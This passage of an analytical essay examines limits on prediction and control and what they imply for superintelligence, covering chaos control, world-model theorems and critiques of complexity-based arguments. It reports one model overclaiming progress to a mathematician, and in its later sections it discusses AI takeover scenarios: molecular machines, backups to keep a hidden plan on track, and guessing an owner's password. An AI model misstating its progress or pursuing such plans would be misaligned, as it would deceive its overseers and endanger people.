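Now suppose that at each step we can measure the number to within 0.001 and make a small correction. We measure its distance from 1/3 or 2/3, let the number double, and subtract twice the measured distance. After every step, the remaining error is at most twice the measurement error, or 0.002, and no correction has to be larger than 0.006. Controlling the number for 1,000 steps takes as much information as predicting it that far ahead, but we can collect that information as we go. In principle, slightly more than one new digit per step is enough.

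Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method for this in 1990. A chaotic system keeps passing close to repeating paths like this one, but it soon drifts away because the paths are unstable. Their method is to wait until the system comes near a suitable path, then hold it there with small adjustments. If we could change the number in the doubling example by at most 0.01 at a time, we would typically wait about a hundred steps before starting. Later that year, William Ditto and colleagues used the method to keep a chaotically swaying metal ribbon moving in a regular rhythm by slightly changing a magnetic field.

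This works only if the agent can measure and push the system faster than errors grow. Pinball players manage it when they catch the ball on a flipper, but nobody can yet do it to a storm. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann, who expected that we would predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

An agent can sometimes make its surroundings easier to predict instead. The essay gives the example of warehouses with lines or barcodes on the floor, so that robots can always determine their location. Water in a straight concrete channel is also easier to predict than water in a winding river.

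### Irreversible actions

A planner cannot rely on correcting mistakes later if the first one is irreversible. Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of reaching a town, where it would do £50 million of damage. Breaching a levee upstream would save the town but flood farmland, at a cost of £20 million. If tomorrow's forecast will show whether the storm will reach the town, and there will still be time to breach the levee, the council should wait. It will then breach the levee only if the storm is coming, so the expected cost is 0.3 × £20 million, or £6 million, compared with £20 million for breaching it now.

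If the water will arrive before the forecast does, the council has to decide today, relying on its prediction. Leaving the levee alone has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 million, or 15 million, which is better than 20 million. But it is better only if the probability is below 40%. If the true probability is 60%, the expected cost is 30 million, and no later observation can help.

Almost every action is irreversible in a strict sense. For example, nobody can put released water back into a reservoir, but this does little harm if the next rain refills the reservoir. Feedback fails when an action makes something important permanently unattainable before the agent can learn that the action was a mistake.

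### Must a capable agent contain a model?

If feedback can replace so much prediction, an agent might not need a model of its world. A thermostat keeps a room warm without representing how heat moves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents that are good at many long tasks must contain a world model. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that other researchers use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

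The theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals made up of as many as n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate each P = P(s′ | s, a) with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In this method, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a stiff sluice opens 30% of the time when someone presses a button. The agent's goal is either to turn left, press the button 20 times and get at most k openings, or to turn right, press it 20 times and get more than k. An ideal agent turns right when k is 5 or less and left when k is 6 or more, because the probability of at most 5 openings is 42% and the probability of at most 6 is 61%. We can infer the sluice's 30% chance of opening from the switch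 at k = 6, since 6 out of 20 is 30%.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can act without revealing anything useful about the probabilities. An agent with one fixed goal also needs much less information than a general one. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5^20 ways to assign an action to each state. Knowing which is best provides at most about 46 bits, while a full model of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

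Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random environment of that size. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the longest goal that the agent handled well on average.

The guarantee is weak unless n is large. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the error can be as large as 0.10. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require competence at goals with nearly 4,700 subgoals.

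Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents can't be that reliable across all goals. They prove that for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal agent without memory will exceed that rate on some long enough goal. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each subgoal falls below half the best possible rate after 69 subgoals, because small errors compound. They therefore test the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. With δ = 0.05, n = 50 and P = 0.3, their bound on the error is about 0.023, compared with 0.095 from the original theorem. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model but can't discover an unknown probability.

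*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gets a better bound from simpler goals. We can ask whether the agent would rather try for one opening of the sluice or for several failures in a row. If the chance of opening is 30%, an ideal agent prefers three failures in a row to one opening (34% against 30%), but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (30% against 24%). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

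Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe. He acknowledges an odd feature of the second extension, which is that the goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. To pass the test, the agent only has to pick the likelier bet and then move at random until the right situations come up. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

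Richens and colleagues conclude that no one can build a general agent without it learning a model, and that the difficulty of learning about the world limits what any agent can do. This seems right for agents that meet the assumptions. But the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information for someone to extract the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the agent computes its plans from them. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to simulate its world in full detail. If coarse states of the river are enough to predict later coarse states, and all the goals are stated in terms of them, an agent could meet every goal with a model of only those states.

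The theorem's bound is also loose for rare events. If a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time the keeper fills it to the top, then with n = 50 and δ = 0.05 the permitted error is about 0.0065, more than six times the probability of failure. An agent could pass every test while treating failure as impossible. The proof also assumes that the environment's rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible actions, such as filling a dam until it breaks permanently.

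## Arguments about what a superintelligence could predict

Several writers have used limits like these to argue about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. A limit on how well any agent can perform doesn't by itself show how far such an AI could outperform people, though some writers conclude that it could do little that people can't. Most adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence would have no advantage over them at that game. No person or program can play chess perfectly, but programs can still beat the best human players.

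### The argument from complexity

The writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold have each argued that hard problems will hold AI back. Naam's main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so steeply with their size. Myhrvold pointed to mathematical problems that will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and inferred that people who work on such problems need never fear for lack of work. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reduces the argument to a chain of premises:

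1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are in hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term effects.

If this is true of each AI, and the combined effects of all AIs are also small, AI will change little. The argument is mostly about ranking actions, since its examples, such as planning routes and playing games, are searches for the best option. It is an attempt to derive a limit on the best agent's advantage from a limit that applies to every agent.

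Branwen answers the first premise by arguing that hardness proofs concern exact answers to every possible instance, which agents rarely need. Typical instances are often easier, and a nearly optimal answer is often good enough. An agent may also be able to avoid the hard problem, as the US National Security Agency does when it gets around encryption by stealing keys, tapping cables and planting devices in computers while they are in the post, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, supports the point about typical cases. It says that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

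This reply doesn't cover every case. Carelessly built computer systems have flaws that let people bypass their security, but there is no similar shortcut to knowing next month's weather. Approximation doesn't always help either, since estimating a probability given some evidence to within any error below one half is NP-hard. So the first premise is true of some tasks but not all, and the essay gives no way to tell in advance which tasks it is true of.

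### Faster computers and better methods

The third premise depends on how quickly the work grows with the problem's size, n. If it grows as n², an agent with a thousand times the computing power can handle problems about 32 times as large. If it doubles with each added variable, the agent can handle only ten more variables. Branwen argues that better code and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude, which would allow inputs several times larger. That is true if the work grows as n², but not if it doubles with each added variable.

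But in many exponential problems, the work grows more slowly than that. If each variable adds 5% to the work, a thousandfold speed-up allows about 142 more variables. A method that reduces the growth from 100% per variable to 5% would help far more than the extra hardware, so two agents with the same computer could differ greatly in which problems they can solve.

P ≠ NP wouldn't prevent machines from outperforming people. In a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Scott Aaronson points out that P ≠ NP would limit all digital computers and plausibly human brains too, so it implies nothing about the difference between them. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not fast solutions to every NP problem. This seems decisive against Myhrvold's inference, because a problem that is intractable for every computer would protect people's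 jobs only if brains can do something that computers can't.

Naam also applies the argument to AI research. He calculates that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from dividing the square root of 2 (about 1.41) by 2. Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent as the original.

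The figure also conflicts with its own starting point. Suppose a team at level 1 can build an AI at level 2 in a year. If difficulty grows as the square of the level, an agent at level L can build one at level 2√L in the same time. The first AI's successor would be at level 2.8 and the next at 3.4, and the series would level off at 4. Progress runs out, as Naam argued in a later post, but above the first AI's level. If each generation had twice as much computing time, the ceiling would rise to 8. Branwen objects more generally that Naam holds the AI's resources fixed. How quickly an AI could get more resources is a separate question, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Nobody has a unit for these levels, so the numbers only illustrate the logic.

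### The value of a small advantage

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports an experiment on how much extra search helps in chess. The program Stockfish played itself for 20 moves in each of 100 games. For each game, a search of about 2^34 positions, which took around four hours, then picked the three best moves as a benchmark. A search of 2^30 positions was no more likely to choose one of these moves than a search of 2^23, although it was 128 times as large. Beyond about 2^19 positions, doubling the search changed the chosen move only 5% of the time.

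The paper concludes from this and from chaos that superintelligent machines may be at most slightly more capable than people. But small gains in each decision can add up to near-certain victory. The paper itself estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. If each doubling of the search gave a 60% score against the previous version, ten doublings would give about 98% against the original, because the odds multiply under the standard rating formula (1.5^10 is about 58). The true gain is probably smaller, since some of the changes must be between equally good moves.

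Branwen makes a similar calculation from the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen and the rating of the 2016 chess program Komodo. Komodo's expected score is 94% in a single game and, if we ignore draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

Such examples come from contests, where a slight advantage over a rival can win the whole prize, but many decisions involve no rival. In the levee example, the council's best choice without a forecast had an expected cost of £15 million, and a perfect forecast reduced it to £6 million. A predictor could therefore be worth at most £9 million to the council in that decision, unless it also identified a new option.

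In reply to the fifth premise, Branwen argues that advantages compound. An investor who earns 1% a year more than everyone else will double their relative wealth in 70 years. This assumes that the advantage lasts, but rivals often copy whatever works. AI systems can also be copied in huge numbers, while a champion Go player takes 15 years or more to train. But copies of one system share its mistakes, so their forecasts aren't independent.

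Branwen also compares animals' neuron counts. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and humans have about 113 times as many as a cat. Despite these diminishing returns, humans took over the planet. The comparison shows that diminishing returns are compatible with huge effects, but neuron counts are a poor guide to which animals will have such effects, because by Branwen's figures elephants have three times as many neurons as humans.

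Mathematics is a more direct test of Myhrvold's claim. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is that a map defined by polynomials never sends two different points to the same place if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere. In the counterexample, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place. Checking this takes only routine algebra, but nobody had found such a map before.

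The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that AI systems lack the "nose" that people have for when an approach is worth continuing. When he worked on open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced a question to a narrower one when it had made no real progress. This may be true of that model, but complexity theory gives no reason to expect the gap to last. Human mathematicians face the same enormous search trees and get through them with judgement that a machine might learn.

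### Improving a predictor from within

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that an AI able to improve itself might become vastly more intelligent in a short time. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to refute this by asking how much an AI could improve its predictions by modifying itself. In Bostrom's model, intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it, O, divided by its resistance to improvement, R:

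dI/dt = O/R

If the effort grows in proportion to I and the resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the resistance also grows in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly and there is no explosion.

Benthall then considers a system that predicts by Bayes' rule, updating the probability of a hypothesis H when it sees data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

The system could apply Bayes' rule more accurately, until it made no errors, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. A better prior, P(H), would help, but the system has no intelligent way to choose one, because anything it learns about the world counts as data. Better data would also help, but the system can't get it by modifying itself. Benthall concludes that a system wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion by changing its own algorithms, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to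 who controls data.

Limited data restricts how accurate a prediction can be. Suppose a river has flooded in 5 of the past 50 years. If the council has no other evidence, it would estimate the yearly risk at 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Halving that error would take 200 years of records, and more thinking can't replace the missing years. A cleverer analyst might still do better by finding evidence that others overlooked, such as old sediment or records from similar rivers.

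The other limits are less of a problem for Bostrom's argument. An exact Bayesian update in a causal network is #P-hard to compute, so an AI with a large model of the world would have to approximate, and its approximations could leave a lot of room for improvement. An AI with limited computing power can also improve its initial probabilities by thinking, as mathematicians do when they notice that two quantities are related. Steady growth isn't necessarily slow either. An AI that gained as much ability each month as its original team had would soon be far more capable than that team.

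Benthall's argument therefore limits how accurate an AI's probabilities can become through self-modification alone. The limit applies to absolute accuracy, and the argument does not estimate how far below it people are. Benthall accepts that faster hardware and better data could improve predictions, and that the difficulty of getting either depends on the AI's surroundings.

### Uncertainty that computing can't remove

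Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2016 that uncertainty fundamentally limits intelligent decisions. Every practical model leaves things out, and its errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. Reducing these errors takes exponentially more computation, so beyond some point the future is too uncertain for extra computing power to help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a preprint first written in 2016, quotes and answers this argument.

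*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues in reply that the existence of a limit on prediction doesn't mean people are near it. It cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that identified superforecasters. The tournament used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other forecasters 0.37. These scores are equivalent to always giving the true outcome a probability of about 65% and 57%, respectively. A year later, the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to 81%, though on different questions.

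The superforecasters broke questions into parts and considered more possibilities than other people did. Rounding their probabilities to the nearest 5% made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information. The preprint cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein, which found that people can usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps when they simulate events in their heads. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict Poland's move to a market economy fairly well. But the professor overestimated how fast unemployment would rise, because the government closed unproductive factories more slowly than it had promised. An AI could include more causes and revise its model after such a mistake.

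Most of this evidence concerns events less than a year away. The preprint also quotes Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock, in which experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the difficulty of predicting such events rather than to failings in the experts, and asked how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. People may already predict the answers to questions like this almost as well as is possible, in which case a superintelligence would have little advantage.

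A subject can become more predictable as predictors improve. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. An unpredictable event can also have predictable consequences. *How Feasible* cites Tetlock's suggestion that superforecasters could have predicted much of what followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, even if nobody could have foreseen the attacks.

Lawrence's argument limits exact predictions and, far enough ahead, how useful probabilities are. It limits rankings less directly, since a rough estimate can be enough for a decision like the council's about the barrier.

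### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "That Alien Message" argues that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. In its story, unusually clever people discover that their world is a simulation when messages from outside appear in the stars. The outside world runs so slowly relative to theirs that they have years to study each message. They work out the physics of the outside world and eventually gain control of it.

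Yudkowsky also claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

This is less impressive than it sounds for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, because Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program before the first frame arrives, including programs that calculate motion using general relativity. It is harder to say how much three frames would favour such a program over its rivals.

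The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this and concluded that three frames wouldn't be enough to deduce general relativity, or even Newton's law of gravity. A short calculation shows the difficulty. If the apple's heights in the three frames are y_1, y_2 and y_3, and the frames are a time Δt apart, its acceleration is

(y_3 − 2y_2 + y_1) / Δt²

Fitting a constant acceleration to the apple's fall uses up all three measurements, so none are left to test whether the acceleration is constant, let alone whether it depends on the Earth's mass. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped in the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. General relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion, which over this distance is less than the width of an atom. The apple's motion therefore can't favour general relativity, and any simpler theory that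 also fits the frames keeps its initial advantage.

The frames do contain more than three heights. At 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, they hold about 22 million bits, which is probably enough to write out the known laws of physics several times over. They might show bent grass, shadows and reflections, which carry some information about physics. But most of the bits describe the particular apple, the lighting and the camera's noise. The frames could hold enough bits to write out the laws of physics and still not distinguish between theories of gravity.

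Titotal's objection limits the probabilities that anyone could justify from those frames. This is again a limit on absolute performance, and a superintelligence could still learn much more from the frames than a person would. As titotal acknowledges, the objection also matters little in practice for an AI with Internet access, which could look up the laws of physics.

### Designing materials without experiments

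Titotal's second test concerns what an AI could do with the known laws. It involves the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED, for example. The wavefunction is too large for an exact calculation, so physicists use approximations. Titotal compares a fast one called LDA with a more accurate one called GW, assuming that a supercomputer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons.

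| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods take polynomial time, but they soon become unusable as the system grows. LDA also often gives band gaps that are wrong by a factor of two, and even the full version of GW is wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary material, and that a superintelligence might not find one either, because such a method may be mathematically impossible.

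On LessWrong, one reader replied that AlphaFold had overcome the same kind of obstacle, since the exact equations for a protein are also extremely complex. Titotal answered that success on one problem is little evidence of how hard another is. Another reader said that treating chemical bonds as springs models proteins fairly well, whereas a band gap depends more directly on quantum effects. A third, a former experimental physicist, doubted that theorists would still be using GW in a century. These points all seem reasonable, and together they leave it unclear how much better an AI could do.

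An engineer often doesn't need an accurate band gap, though. Titotal describes how researchers screen thousands of candidate materials with a rough method and then test those that pass with a better one. For 10,000 candidates with 100 electrons each, GW would take 1.9 years to test them all. If LDA first eliminated 90% of them, the whole search would take about 11 weeks. LDA's errors may eliminate the best candidate, but the researchers only need to find a good one, which they can then make in a laboratory.

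Titotal uses the example to criticise a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI designs molecular machines, gets a laboratory to make the first parts, and overpowers humanity. Titotal divides the plan into five steps and thinks it more than 99% likely that at least one could not feasibly be worked out with almost no experiments. An AI that had to experiment would need more time, make more mistakes and give people more chances to notice.

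Several readers accepted much of this but denied that it made people safe. An AI could choose a plan that relied on known technology, or one in which people had already given it control of weapons and factories. It could also keep backups. If each of five steps works 94% of the time, the whole plan works 73% of the time. With one independent backup for each step, that rises to 98%. This assumes that the AI can recover from a failure, but a failed step might alert people to the plan.

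A similar disagreement arose over whether an AI could guess a ten-character password on the first try after chatting with its owner for a week. Titotal argued that the chat would reveal the owner's age or native language but not, say, the name of a childhood cat. Readers replied that the AI could look for a flaw in the computer instead, and that many people choose obvious passwords. Titotal objected that someone can always say a superintelligence would think of another way, which makes the claim impossible to refute. That objection is fair, but so is the readers' point that showing that one method is infeasible doesn't rule out the others.

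Titotal's argument thus implies a limit on how accurately either people or AIs can predict the behaviour of an untested design. Because the limit applies to both, it doesn't restrict an AI's overall advantage over people. It does make it less likely that an AI could carry out a complicated new plan quickly and secretly, since every part would have to work the first time.

### A claimed proof about learning from people

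The most formal of these arguments is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that producing human-like intelligence through machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of how people behave in them, and who can use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program of limited length that chooses a human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

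The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive labelled examples and a promise that either some short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. We have to decide which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues use a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara to show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this in general.

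Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could give it the labelled examples as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test each resulting program on new examples. If the best program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise none would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that differ from people in a huge number of situations.

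In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof is flawed because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, while examples of human behaviour can't. The proof requires a method that learns every pattern an efficient process could generate, including deliberately scrambled ones, but Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on people. If the proof were valid for human behaviour, we could replace "human behaviour" with "whether a picture is lighter or darker than average grey" and prove that this is impossible to learn too, although a computer can learn it easily.

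This objection seems correct. The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already believed. Applying it to people is the same mistake as calling one particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. Language models are further evidence against applying it this way, because they predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and writing is a kind of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that such systems fail when tested carefully in unfamiliar situations. That may be true, but the standard in their theorem is much lower. A system only has to do noticeably better than chance on situations drawn from the same source as its examples.

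Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-like intelligence can be learned. A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learning methods that are particularly suited to that behaviour, as some neural networks are to pictures. It might instead focus on cases where people carry out complicated algorithms, such as encrypting messages with a secret random key. Nobody could learn to predict those messages, but failing to do so wouldn't show that an AI lacked human-like intelligence.

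*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists the objection as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior* and adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process can do this efficiently, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such luck. Another possibility follows from Guerzhoy's criticism of the proof. Producing one species on one planet is a single instance of the problem, which evolution could have solved in a few billion years even if the general problem is intractable.

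If the theorem did apply to people, no AI could learn from observation to predict human behaviour even slightly better than chance. This would limit how well an AI could learn in absolute terms, rather than its advantage over humans, and it would be hard to reconcile with how well people learn to predict each other.
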